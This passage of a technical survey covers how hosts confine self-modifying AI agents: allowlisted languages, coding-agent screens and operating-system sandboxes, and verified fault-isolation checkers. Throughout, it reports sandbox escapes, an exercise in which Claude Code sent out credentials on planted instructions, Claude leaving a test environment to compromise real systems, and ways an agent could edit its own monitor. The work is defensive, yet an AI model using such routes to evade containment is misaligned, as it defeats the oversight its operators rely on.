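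Elastic then designed its own language, Painless, which became the default in version 5.0 in October 2016. Version 6.0 removed Groovy. Painless looks much like Java, but a script can use only the classes, methods and fields on an allowlist. The compiler checks each name against the list. If the compiler can't tell an object's type, Painless checks the name against the same list at run time. Scripts can't use Java's general reflection features, and a counter stops loops that run too long.

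Designing its own language made the allowlist manageable for Elastic. Elastic had to anticipate what Groovy, a large existing language, could do with each permitted object, whereas a Painless script can call only the methods someone has added to the list. A reviewer can examine each addition individually. The allowlist can still contain a mistake, and the compiler and the Java runtime remain in the trusted base. Elastic also restricted the application itself, and Mullan names Elasticsearch as one of the few applications that shipped with a Security Manager policy limiting their own operations.

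RestrictedPython limits what programs written in an existing language can do. The Zope web-development project created it so that site administrators could run scripts written through the web, and still maintains it. RestrictedPython parses the source and accepts only the kinds of syntax it knows. It rejects names that begin with an underscore, which Python uses for most of its internals. It also rewrites the program so that reading an attribute, fetching an item or changing an object first calls a guard function supplied by the host. In Hamlen and colleagues' terms, it combines a static check with a program rewriter.

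RestrictedPython's maintainers claim less for it than rexec's developers did. They describe it as a tool for defining a trusted environment in which to run untrusted code, and they state in the documentation that it is not a sandbox or a secured environment. Developers who embed it must choose the available functions and write suitable guards, and a careless choice can undo the protection. The maintainers support only CPython because other interpreters may behave in ways the restrictions don't cover.

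Even so, RestrictedPython has had all four kinds of failure. Its advisories include these:

- In July 2023 the maintainers fixed a route through which code could inspect the running program's call stack (reflection).
- In August 2023 they restricted string formatting, which could read attributes without calling the guards (trusted library code).
- In September 2024 they closed a leak through information that newer versions of Python attach to error objects (a later addition to the language).
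- In January 2025 they dropped support for a recent form of error handling, because a type-confusion bug in CPython made it unsafe (a bug in the runtime).

Four serious holes in 18 months is a poor record for the only barrier against a determined attacker. That record may be acceptable for a site whose script authors are known and mostly well-meaning, especially if the maintainers respond quickly. But a self-modifying agent might search for such holes over many rounds, as participants in the pysandbox contest did for a day, and fixing a hole after an escape doesn't undo the escape.

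Both surviving designs also depend on a narrow task. A Painless script computes a value or updates a document, and a Zope script mostly assembles a page from objects the site provides. An agent's harness has to read and write files, start other programs and call a language model. If the allowlist includes a function that starts any program the agent names, the check no longer controls what happens on the machine, because that program can be written in any language. To enforce R2, the host would have to put its own guard on each such function or confine the started programs from outside.

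## How deployed coding agents screen and contain code

Coding agents need many of the powers that Painless and RestrictedPython leave out. They edit files, install libraries, run tests and start other programs, often on a developer's own machine. Their makers screen code and commands before execution, using lists of permitted imports, filters on the parsed program, restricted Python interpreters and rules about shell commands. Several makers tell users not to rely on these screens against hostile code, and they increasingly use operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits to contain it.

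### Restricted Python interpreters

In smolagents, an open-source framework from the AI company Hugging Face, the model writes each action as a short Python program. By default, a custom interpreter parses the program and evaluates its syntax tree piece by piece. An early version of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* states that the interpreter imports only libraries on a list the user supplies, performs only operations its developers have defined, and stops after a set number of operations. Hugging Face later made the interpreter check every value that a step returns and block dangerous functions and modules.

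The developers had never seen the interpreter let an agent damage anything, but they called it "not watertight". In their example, if the user permits an image-processing library, a model could save thousands of images until the disk is full, and every line of its program would comply with the import list. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* warns more bluntly, for version 1.26, that the local interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and tells users to run untrusted code remotely, such as in a Docker container or a hosted virtual machine.

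Two entries in the US government's database of software flaws support the warning. NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* reports that version 1.14.0 of the interpreter let untrusted code escape "despite employing static and dynamic checks". The code escaped through permitted modules and functions, the same trusted-library problem that affected Java and pysandbox. NIST's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail*, from 2026, records that the fix for another flaw in the same interpreter was incomplete.

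NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found the same problem in PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. According to NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, PandasAI filtered the code before running it, but the filter did not control access to other libraries that the permitted ones had imported. NVIDIA reported the problem in June 2024, and the maintainers released a first fix in July. On 20 November the maintainers confirmed that the fix blocked the original demonstration attack, but five days later NVIDIA sent them a new one that still worked. The maintainers also provided an extension that runs the code in a container.

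The security company NCC Group advises smolagents users not to add to the list of modules an agent may import. If an agent needs a database or the internet, NCC Group recommends that its developer write a specific tool with its own constraints. For R2 (the new version never writes outside its workspace), that would mean a `save` tool that checks each path, instead of a general file library. Because a self-modifying agent also edits its tools, the host would have to keep the constrained tools somewhere the agent can't write, and let the agent build new tools only on top of them.

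Two smaller projects also treat their checks as partial. KodeAgent's *Code Security* lists prohibited actions, such as leaving the workspace or calling Python's run-time evaluator, and has a reviewer that can block code and give a reason. Code that passes still runs in an isolated environment. The Python tool hermetic can block network access, file writes or the launch of new programs by replacing the Python functions that perform them. Its maintainer promises that if a gap can't be fixed, the documentation will tell users to pair hermetic with a real sandbox.

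### An interpreter without the dangerous operations

Monty, from the software company Pydantic, runs a subset of Python in an interpreter written from scratch in Rust. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that sandboxed code can't open a file or a network connection because the interpreter contains no operation that does so. When a program requests a file, Monty pauses and passes a description of the request to a component on the host, which determines how to handle it.

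This limit doesn't depend on recognising forbidden names. Monty can support run-time evaluation, which a denylist has to forbid, because code that a program builds while running can do no more than the program that built it. To enforce R2, a host could attach only the workspace folder. Monty opens that folder once and resolves every later path from there, so a link inside the folder can't lead out of it. The path test in Python's old rexec documentation missed such links.

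Pydantic guarantees that code running in Monty can reach only what the host gives it, but not that what the host gives it is safe. If the host supplies a function that fetches any web address, the code has unrestricted network access. The guarantee also holds only if the interpreter is correct. Pydantic tested this in 2026 by offering $5,000 to anyone who could extract a secret stored outside the sandbox. In *Hack Monty*, Hewitt (2026) reports that almost 1.5 million requests came from about 650 network addresses, and that someone extracted the secret in less than 48 hours.

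The cause was a runtime bug in the interpreter's memory management, combined with a small piece of code that the developers had exempted from Rust's usual safety checks. Pydantic fixed the bug, reviewed the other exempted pieces and held further contests. In the third, Pydantic again ran Monty without a second sandbox so that contestants would attack the interpreter itself.

Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* describes the project as experimental and "not ready for prime time". One quick escape doesn't show that the design is unsound, and a young interpreter may become much harder to break as people find its bugs. The software company Prefect, a sponsor of the second contest, pointed out in Pydantic's announcement that an escape from a sandbox embedded in an application compromises the host. Pydantic's Python and JavaScript packages reduce this risk somewhat by running Monty in a separate worker,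 and the commercial version adds operating-system isolation.

### Rules on shell commands

Most coding agents do much of their work through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow an action, deny it or make the agent ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, each rule names a tool and may add a pattern for a command or path. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code applies these rules before the tool runs, starting with the denials, and users can't override a denial set by their administrator.

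Microsoft's editor VS Code can also approve terminal commands automatically. In *Explicitly call out somewhere the limitations of terminal auto approve*, Tyriar, a developer on the project, wrote that the editor would parse each command into a tree from version 1.106. But Tyriar still wanted the documentation to explain that the feature is only "best effort", that it may fail to detect commands inside other commands, and that it assumes the agent's output is not malicious. That assumption is reasonable for a developer who mainly wants fewer interruptions, but it is less safe for a self-modifying agent, whose improvement loop may favour code that gets past the rules.

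### What the text of a command leaves out

Suppose that a rule allows the agent to run any Python script in its workspace, and the agent asks to run this harmless one:

```
python make_report.py
```

The command complies with the rule. The script writes a short report to a folder named in a settings file. If a colleague has set that folder to `/shared/reports`, the script breaks R2, although nobody meant any harm. The command would look the same if the folder were inside the workspace. A more thorough screen could also read the script, but the folder's name isn't there either. The operating system, however, receives the request to create a file in `/shared/reports` and can refuse it.

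In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026), NVIDIA's red team gives its main reason for enforcing limits at the operating-system level. An application can inspect a tool call and its arguments, but once the tool starts another process, the application can neither see nor control that process. An operating-system sandbox covers every process inside it, however that process started. Security advisories from 2026, including one cited by Pillar Security, describe approval checks that examined something other than what later ran.

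Developers can't avoid the problem by forbidding every command that runs other code, because coding agents constantly need to run tests and install packages. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of red-team attacks on deployed agents and concludes that command allowlists offer limited defence against an adversary. Language models that judge each command also offered limited defence, partly because they tend to approve routine requests such as running tests or installing packages. NVIDIA still recommends a strict allowlist for agents that must have a command-line tool, combined with isolation and network limits.

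### From approval prompts to enforced boundaries

Claude Code could originally read files freely, but had to ask its user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests, and that they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

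Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox described earlier, built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Within it, Claude Code can read files and can write in the workspace, but has no network access by default. Approval requests fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe enough. Any program that a command starts is subject to the same limits, as Anthropic notes in its documentation. According to the University of Vermont guide, the sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, so permission rules have to cover that tool.

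Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A container on Anthropic's servers | A temporary file system that lasts for one session |
| Claude Code | The user's machine, in an operating-system sandbox | Files to read, and the workspace to write in, with exceptions the user approves |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's desktop | Folders the user has attached, and permitted network addresses |

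Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic did not expect its users to be able to judge shell commands. The user or an administrator can attach a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletions. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no component outside could grant it an exception. But any failure when the machine started made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the control loop outside and kept code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. The effect could be large for a self-modifying agent, because the control loop is part of what it edits. The virtual machine's limits would not apply to an edited loop running outside it.

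Two incidents convinced Anthropic that the environment has to set the firm limit on what an agent can do. In one, an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out the employee's credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instructions came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have worked.

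The other incident shows that these limits can also be too coarse. Cowork's network allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service, and an outside researcher showed that workspace files could be sent through it to someone else's account. The network proxy checked where traffic was going but not whose account would receive it. It now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential. Anthropic concluded that allowing a destination means allowing every function available there. A list of permitted addresses therefore can't guarantee a rule such as "no data leaves the machine".

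In each of Anthropic's products, established components such as the virtual-machine software held up, and the parts Anthropic wrote itself failed. This is a reason to be wary of custom code filters as well as custom proxies, since few people have attacked either.

NVIDIA's January guidance names three controls as mandatory:

- The sandbox blocks network connections except to known destinations.
- It blocks writes outside the workspace, which is R2.
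- It blocks writes to the agent's configuration files, even those inside the workspace.

The last control exists because configuration files can contain commands, which some agents run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA wants only the user to edit these files, by hand, with no option to approve an agent's proposed changes. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project.

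A self-modifying agent can't fully follow that rule, because NVIDIA's list of protected files includes stored instructions and skills, which such an agent rewrites. The host could instead let the agent edit its instructions and tools, as long as everything they start runs inside the sandbox, and prevent it from editing the permission settings and any commands that run outside the sandbox. R2 needs the same arrangement to protect its own monitor.

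NVIDIA also recommends a virtual machine where possible. Ordinary containers and tools like Seatbelt share the host's operating-system kernel with the code they confine, so a flaw in the kernel could expose the whole machine. The red team's experience supports network limits. Where these were strict, its members had to work through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable, though they could still sometimes get the agent to reveal passwords in conversation.

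Built-in sandboxes have become standard. In October, Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026) found that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had one, though each had gaps. The consultancy Thoughtworks called sandboxing "a sensible default" in *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026). Sandboxes are also available as separate products. In November, Amiet's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (2026), written for Kudelski Security, compared nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. The same month, Willison released three prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or the agent Pi in a Linux sandbox with access only to chosen folders and hosts (*External sandboxes for coding agents*, 2026).

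Operating-system and network sandboxes have had flaws too, including those of leading coding agents, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*. TNG Technology Consulting tried six types of attack on four sandboxes, two of them its own, for *AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026. None blocked every attack, but all did better than no sandbox.

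### The case for keeping static screens

NVIDIA's guidance treats lists of forbidden commands as redundant once the operating system enforces the limits, though perhaps useful if someone has configured the sandbox badly. The security company Sophos blames misconfiguration and miscommunication for three incidents in 2026 in which Claude left a test environment and compromised real companies' systems. A screen with its own settings might still stop some actions that a badly configured sandbox lets through.

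Screens also catch mistakes, which are probably far more common than attacks. Hugging Face claims its checks reduce accidental vulnerabilities, and NVIDIA says filtering reduces opportunistic attacks, though a determined attacker will find a way around it. Some mistakes do damage inside the sandbox, where the operating system permits it. For example, an agent can delete all the source code in its workspace and still comply with R2. A rule requiring user confirmation before any large deletion would catch the obvious ways of doing this.

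Another advantage is that the model gets feedback before the program runs. If a check rejects a program because of a forbidden import, the model can rewrite it with nothing to clean up. When the operating system blocks a write halfway through a run, the agent may have to clean up half-finished work, and the error message may not show which line caused it. In a self-improvement loop, early rejection also avoids testing a version that the host would never accept.

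Parsing a short program takes almost no time, so screening adds very little delay. Isolation has become fairly fast too, so avoiding its delay is a weak reason to use a screen instead. Pydantic timed how long its own sandbox, *Monty*, and several others took to start and run ten commands. Monty needed 1.2 milliseconds, a local Docker container 900 and a remote sandbox service 1,900. The comparison favours Monty because its processes were already running, while the others started from nothing. Even the slowest of these times is under two seconds, and NVIDIA considers the overhead of virtual machines often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

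Makers of coding agents publish little about how often their static screens catch bad code or reject good code. The closest figures are for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model decides whether a command needs the user's approval. Anthropic reports that the model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Unlike a fixed list, the model can take a command's context into account, so these rates don't apply to static screens.

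They do show how quickly misses add up. If an agent made five attempts to overstep, and the classifier missed each with an independent probability of 17%, the chance that at least one got through would be:

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%

Real attempts are not independent. An agent that repeats a blocked command will probably fail again, but one that learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. A self-modifying agent can also build what it learns into its next version.

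A screen adds the most protection when it fails for different reasons than the sandbox behind it. A text check fails when the text doesn't determine what the code will do, as with the report script, but the operating system can still refuse the write. If the sandbox fails because its software has a flaw or its settings are wrong, the text check still works. But if the screen and the sandbox both read their settings from a file the agent can edit, a single self-edit could disable both.

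## Machine-code checks that survive self-modification

Checks on Python source and shell commands fail mainly because the text does not determine what the program will do. Some checks on machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes, avoid this problem by requiring guards. Wherever the code leaves a potentially dangerous value undetermined, it must include a guard that forces the value into a safe range, and the check confirms that every guard is in place. This can work even for programs that rewrite their own instructions while they run. The limits these checks enforce are narrower than R2 (the new version never writes outside its workspace), but a host can use them to enforce R2.

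### Software fault isolation

In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues wanted to let applications load other people's extensions safely without running each in its own process. One example was the database POSTGRES, whose users could add data types written in C. A faulty data type could corrupt the database. Separate processes would have prevented this, but calls between processes were slow.

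Software fault isolation keeps the extension in the same memory space as the application but confines it to two segments, one for its code and one for its data. All addresses in a segment begin with the same digits. Most instructions, such as additions, can't affect anything outside the segments. The unsafe ones are writes and jumps to addresses that the program computes as it runs. Before each of these, the compiler inserts a guard that overwrites the leading digits of the address. Suppose, for simplicity, that addresses are six-digit decimal numbers and that the data segment contains those beginning with 42. The guard then has this effect:

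420315 → 420315

170315 → 420315

A correct address stays the same, while a wrong one now points somewhere in the extension's own data, where a write can damage only the extension. This works without predicting which address the program will compute, which is an undecidable problem.

A program might jump straight to the write and skip the guard. To make this harmless, Wahbe and his co-authors reserved a few registers, the small storage locations inside a processor, for the guards. Every unsafe write takes its address from a reserved register, and only guards may change that register. If the program skips a guard, the write uses the legal address already in the register.

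The host doesn't have to trust the compiler, because a verifier checks each extension when the host loads it. The verifier finds each stretch of code that changes a reserved register, and rejects the extension unless that code leaves a legal address in the register. A program rewriter therefore confines the extension, and a static check confirms that it did so correctly.

Wahbe and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 4% when they restricted an extension's writes and jumps but not its reads, so the extension could still read all of the application's memory. Restricting reads as well raised the average to 22% on one of their two machines and 18% on the other. A call into an extension took about one microsecond, while a round trip between processes through the operating system's pipes took about 200. Extensions could reach the operating system only through trusted code that decided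 whether each request was safe.

### Native Client

The verifier has to know where each instruction begins, which is easy on the processors Wahbe and his co-authors used, where all instructions have the same length. On the x86 processors in most personal computers, instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can encode different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. A jump into the middle of a harmless addition instruction might execute a request to the operating system that doesn't appear in any listing of the program.

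McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006), extended fault isolation to such processors by making instructions line up with fixed boundaries in memory. Google built on this idea in Native Client, a system for running untrusted x86 programs from any website inside a browser. As Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009) explain in *Native Client*, the code consists of 32-byte blocks, later called bundles. A validator accepts a program only if it follows these rules:

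- Read from its first byte, the program consists entirely of permitted instructions.
- No instruction crosses from one bundle into the next.
- Every jump to a fixed address lands on the start of an instruction that the validator found, and never between a guard and the jump it protects.
- Immediately before every jump to a computed address, in the same bundle, a guard rounds the address down to a multiple of 32.

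A modified compiler follows these rules by adding padding instructions that do nothing.

The rules are local, since the validator can check each by looking at one or two instructions and a list of starting points. Together they imply a global limit, that the processor executes only instructions the validator has seen. To prove this, suppose that the processor is at one of those instructions. It can reach the next one in three ways:

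1. It continues to the following instruction, which the validator read next.
2. It jumps to a fixed address, which the validator checked.
3. It jumps to a computed address t. No jump can land between the guard and this jump, so the guard has just replaced t with 32 × ⌊t/32⌋. If t was 1,000, for example, it is now 992. Because no instruction crosses a bundle boundary, an instruction that the validator found starts at every multiple of 32.

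The processor's memory-segment hardware keeps the address within the program's code and all reads and writes within its data. By induction, the program never executes an unseen instruction, whatever input it receives.

This makes a list of permitted instructions much more reliable than a list of names in Python. In Native Client, a program that contains no instruction for calling the operating system can't call it directly. The validator also rejects instructions that would change the memory segments. To use outside services, the program has to jump to one of a fixed set of entry points that the host installed.

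The original validator has fewer than 600 statements of C and checks about 30 megabytes of code per second. Native Client slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by less than 5% on average. Tests of early versions exposed critical defects, including one in the processors themselves. An early validator accepted nearly any combination of prefix bytes, which modify the instruction that follows them, and some combinations froze the machine until someone cut the power. Yee and colleagues could no longer reproduce the problem after they allowed only prefixes with a known use, so the allowlist protected against processor faults that nobody had catalogued.

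### Programs that change their own instructions

Native Client originally made a program's code read-only once it had loaded. This ruled out just-in-time compilers like the one Myreen verified. It also ruled out an optimisation in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. V8 stores facts about objects in its machine instructions and patches the instructions when the facts change. Turning this optimisation off made V8 about 12 times slower.

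Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code*, extended Native Client to such programs. A program still can't write to executable memory. It prepares new code in its ordinary data memory and asks a trusted runtime to install it. The runtime then does the following:

1. It checks that the destination is in executable memory and starts at a bundle boundary.
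2. It copies the new code into its own private memory.
3. It runs the usual validator on the copy.
4. It confirms that the destination is unused and reserves it.
5. It copies the validated code to the destination.

The private copy prevents the program from swapping in different code after the check. During the last step, the runtime keeps a halt instruction at the start of each bundle until the rest of the code is in place. Other code can enter a bundle only at its start, so a thread (one of several strands of the program running at once) that arrives early hits a halt, which ends the whole program.

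Editing code that is already installed is harder, because other instructions may jump to it. Suppose a program replaces two short instructions with one long one. The new instruction may be harmless by itself, but an existing jump to the second short instruction would now land in the middle of the long one. The runtime therefore accepts an edit only if it meets further conditions:

- The new code follows all the ordinary Native Client rules.
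- It has the same address and size as the old code, and lies within a single region, meaning a block of code that the runtime installed as a unit.
- Its fixed jumps land on instruction starts in the same region.
- Its instructions begin and end exactly where the old ones did.
- It keeps every existing guard unchanged and adds no new guarded instructions.

The safety argument is again an induction, this time over edits. Let Sₙ be the statement that, after n changes, every address the program can reach is the start of a validated instruction and every guard is intact. The validator establishes S₀. Installing a new region preserves the statement, because the validator has checked the region and other code can enter it only at bundle boundaries. Editing a region also preserves it, because every old jump still lands on the start of an instruction. Therefore:

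S₀ ∧ (Sₙ ⇒ Sₙ₊₁ for every permitted change) ⇒ Sₙ for all n

After each edit, the runtime rechecks only the bundles that changed and any that the changed instructions jump to directly. If a program needs a different layout, it can delete a region and install another in its place. The runtime waits until every thread has called it after the deletion before reusing the memory, so that no sleeping thread resumes in the middle of a new instruction.

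These conditions concern only confinement. Unlike Myreen's theorems, they don't guarantee that the generated code gives the same result as the source program, so the same checks work for any compiler and any language.

While one processor core overwrites an instruction, another core may execute a mixture of old and new bytes. Ansel and colleagues could produce corrupted instructions this way on every processor they tested. They point out in their conference slides that such a mixture could be a jump out of the sandbox, even if both the old and new instructions are harmless. Checking the text of both versions therefore wouldn't reveal the danger. Where possible, the runtime replaces an instruction in a single indivisible write. Otherwise it writes a halt over the first byte, synchronises all the cores, writes the remaining bytes, synchronises again, and writes the correct first byte last.

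### What the Mono and V8 ports cost

To test the design, Ansel and his co-authors adapted V8 and Mono, a system that runs C# programs, to work inside the extended sandbox. They measured V8 with two sets of benchmarks.

| Port | Lines added or changed | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mono, 32-bit | 2,469 (0.64%) | 2% |
| Mono, 64-bit | 3,240 (0.83%) | 21% |
| V8, 32-bit | 1,972 (1.04%) | 28% and 32% |
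| V8, 64-bit | 5,005 (2.63%) | 51% and 60% |

The 64-bit versions are slower partly because 64-bit x86 processors lack the segment hardware, so ordinary reads and writes need guards too. The worst result was a 196% slowdown on a group of cryptography benchmarks in 64-bit V8. That was mostly due to a shortcut in the port, which stored large integers in memory instead of registers.

Checking the edits accounted for only about 2% of the total slowdown in 32-bit V8 and 5% in 64-bit V8, while padding and guards accounted for most of the rest. Very frequent edits can still slow a program substantially. On a newer version of V8, one benchmark initially ran about 22 times slower in the sandbox than outside it. Making V8 modify its code less often and reducing padding cut that slowdown to 31% and the average slowdown to 19%.

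For most self-modifying agents this overhead would be small, since a harness changes far less often than V8's code and spends much of its time waiting for a language model. The host also doesn't have to trust the ported code, which was about 190,000 lines for V8 and more than 386,000 for Mono. Inside Native Client, a bug in either can corrupt the program it is running but can't give that program access to the host's memory. With pysandbox, by contrast, a flaw anywhere in the Python interpreter could let untrusted code escape.

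A host could also put a Python interpreter and the agent's harness inside such a sandbox. The validator would check the interpreter's machine code, and the agent's Python self-edits would be data that the interpreter reads. These edits could not break the limits on memory and jumps, which hold for any data.

### How far people have verified the validators

All of this depends on the validator being correct. Google's public security contest in 2009 revealed exploitable bugs in early versions of Native Client's checker. McCamant and Morrisett had used a proof assistant to show that seven x86 instructions respected the rules of their own system, but they had not proved their checker correct. Other researchers later found several bugs in its instruction decoder.

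In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues built a replacement for the 32-bit Native Client checker and proved it correct with the proof assistant Coq. They began with a formal model of the processor that can decode more than 130 instructions and defines the effects of more than 70. They tested the model against a real processor on over 10 million executed instructions. When they tried to prove that no byte sequence has two meanings, they found an error in the model that tests with compiled programs had missed, a wrong bit in a rarely used form of one instruction.

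The RockSalt checker compares the program's bytes with three patterns: instructions that don't jump, jumps to fixed addresses, and guards followed by computed jumps. It rejects anything else. Coq generates the tables for these patterns from a description of the instructions, so the checker itself is about 80 lines of Coq. The proof shows that an accepted program always returns to a safe state after one instruction, or after two when it executes a guard and its jump. In a safe state, the memory limits are intact, the code is unchanged, and the processor is at an instruction that the checker matched.

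The model and checker definitions took about 5,000 lines, and the proofs another 10,000. RockSalt was also faster than Google's checker, taking 0.24 seconds instead of 0.90 on a generated program of about 200,000 lines of C.

RockSalt's proof has several gaps. Morrisett and colleagues translated the checker from Coq into C by hand, and tested the translation but did not prove it correct. Their model leaves out floating-point arithmetic and programs with several threads. Their definition of a safe state requires the original code to remain in memory, so the proof doesn't cover the extension for self-modifying programs. The argument for that extension's safety is convincing, but the hardest part of the extension is coordinating several threads, which RockSalt's model doesn't include.

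### WebAssembly and VeriWasm

WebAssembly is a portable low-level language designed to be easy to sandbox. Browsers run it, the network company Fastly uses it to keep customers' programs apart within one process, and Mozilla uses it to confine some third-party libraries in Firefox. A WebAssembly program arrives as a module, which the host validates before running it.

Validation works because every WebAssembly instruction has fixed types for the values it takes and returns. The validator can determine the types of all values at every point by going through each function once. It rejects a function that uses a value as the wrong type or refers to a variable that doesn't exist. WebAssembly has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary address, so a program can only branch within blocks and loops or call functions. The code is also separate from the memory that the program can write, so a program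 that generates new code needs its host to load that code as another module, which the host validates like the first.

A module's text doesn't determine every memory address the program will use or every entry it will look up in its table of functions, so the compiler that translates the module into machine code has to insert checks for these. An error in the compiler can therefore undo what validation established. A faulty optimisation in Lucet, Fastly's compiler, once let specially written modules escape the sandbox and read arbitrary memory.

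Johnson, Thien and colleagues, in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (2021), whose title means "Trust, but verify", responded with VeriWasm, which checks Lucet's output instead of Lucet itself. VeriWasm verifies that a program stays within its main memory, its stack and its global variables, and that it jumps only to valid places. For main memory, Lucet computes each address as a base plus two offsets. If each offset is less than 2³² bytes, or 4 gigabytes, then:

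base ≤ address < base + 8 GB

Lucet reserves exactly this range. The program can use the lower half, and any access to the upper half causes a fault. VeriWasm therefore only has to confirm that the base is right and that each offset is small enough.

VeriWasm's analysis is more complicated than Native Client's because Lucet optimises code after inserting the tests. Lucet may move a test out of a loop or remove one that looks redundant, so VeriWasm has to follow values through a whole function. Proving the analysis sound in Coq revealed several missing checks in early versions. One was a check that a function restores certain registers before it returns, which a malicious function might not do.

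VeriWasm caught all 11 bugs in a collection drawn from Lucet and older fault-isolation systems. It also accepted all 119 real modules and benchmarks that Johnson and colleagues tried, including 103 in use by Fastly's customers. A sound check must reject some good programs, but these results show that it may reject very few if a compiler produces code in a form the check can analyze. VeriWasm took a median of less than two seconds per module and at most about three minutes. That is fast enough for nightly builds, and probably for an agent's self-edits, but too slow for just-in-time compilation. The proof covers neither the disassembler that decodes the machine code nor the runtime that provides memory and access to the operating system.

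### The eBPF verifier

Linux uses a more ambitious static analysis for eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into the kernel, for instance to filter network traffic. The eBPF verifier follows the paths a program might take and calculates the range of values each register could hold. If the whole range for a memory access is within bounds, the verifier accepts the access, usually without a guard. Unlike Necula and Lee's kernel extensions, eBPF programs don't have to come with a proof of safety, so the verifier has to establish that they are safe.

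Avoiding guards makes programs faster but soundness harder to achieve. In 2020 and 2021, researchers reported errors in how the verifier calculated ranges for 32-bit operations. These errors led it to accept programs that could read and write kernel memory outside their bounds. Researchers have since used automated provers to check the range calculations against a formal definition of soundness.

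A fault-isolation guard is less sensitive to such errors because it forces an address into the permitted segment even if predictions about that address were wrong. With range analysis, one wrong rule for an arithmetic operation can let a program escape confinement. Native Client's validator had bugs too, but it relies on much less information about what a program computes, so it has fewer rules that could be wrong.

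### What these checks confine

Native Client confines a program's memory accesses, its jumps and the points at which it can enter the host's code. None of the four example rules mentions any of these. R2 is about files, and a Native Client program can't open local files unless a trusted service opens them for it.

Yee and his co-authors describe a hypothetical photo application that uses such a service to store pictures. The service has to treat every request as potentially hostile, and might limit the application's disk use or restrict it to one directory. The directory restriction enforces R2, but it comes from the service, not the validator. The validator ensures that the program can't write files without going through the service or tamper with the service's memory. Schneider's theory of monitors assumes both.

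The checks don't prevent misuse of a service. If the host gives an agent access to a language model, for example, the agent can send confidential files to the model without breaking any rule about bundles or guards. The validator also doesn't check the services themselves for flaws, and partly for this reason Native Client has a second sandbox that restricts the whole process's requests to the operating system.

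The validator cannot guarantee R3 (the new version behaves as it would if the held-out tests did not exist), because R3 depends on what information the services provide. It also cannot guarantee R4 (the new version eventually finishes every task), because a program can loop forever within its own segment. Wahbe and his co-authors suggested a timer that lets the application stop a call that takes too long.

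### The conditions that make them work

Native Client's guarantees depend on conditions that a denylist for an agent's Python code usually fails to meet.

| Condition | Native Client with its extension | Denylist on an agent's Python code |
|---|---|---|
| The check covers all code that can run | Bundles and guards keep the processor on validated instructions | The program can build code from strings as it runs |
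| Unknown constructs fail | The validator accepts only permitted instructions | Anything missing from the list passes |
| Something controls values that the text leaves open | Guards or hardware limit every computed address | Nothing does, unless the host adds guards |
| Only a trusted component can install code | The runtime copies, validates and installs it | An agent that can write to its live harness can skip the check |
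| Edits preserve what earlier checks relied on | Instruction boundaries and guards stay fixed | A change in one file can alter what a name means in another |
| Exits are few and check their own requests | The program can enter the host only at fixed points | Code can call a large library with the host's full powers |

Some of these conditions are easy to meet in any language. A host can make the running harness read-only and have the agent submit each edit to a separate process, which copies the edit, checks the copy and installs exactly what it checked. The host can also recheck the whole harness after every edit. This takes little compute because harnesses are small, and it removes the need to prove that an edit to one file leaves the checks on the others valid.

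Covering all code and controlling computed values are much harder in ordinary Python, because the language was not designed for either. The host can avoid both problems by confining the interpreter instead of the Python code, as the V8 and Mono ports do. The host then no longer predicts an edit's effects from its source, and relies on services outside the sandbox to refuse forbidden requests.

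## Languages in which code can use only what it is handed

When a Python interpreter is confined from outside, an agent's code can still refer to anything the interpreter offers. In some other languages, a program can't refer to a file or a network connection unless code that already has access passes it a reference. In such a language, the host can check a self-edit for R2 (the new version never writes outside its workspace) mainly by looking at which references the new code receives.

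### The object-capability model

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966, for computers that run many programs at once. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. In a 2006 dissertation, Mark Miller worked out the version for programming languages, the object-capability model, in which capabilities are ordinary references to objects. A language fits the model if it meets three conditions:

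- Code has no ambient authority. A program that starts with no references can calculate, but it can't read or change anything outside itself.
- Code can't forge a reference, for example by turning a number into a memory address.
- Authority spreads only through references. Code gets a reference by creating the object, by receiving the reference when it starts, or by exchanging it with other code that it can already reach.

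Suppose that a language with Python's notation met these conditions, and that an agent wrote this function for its next version:

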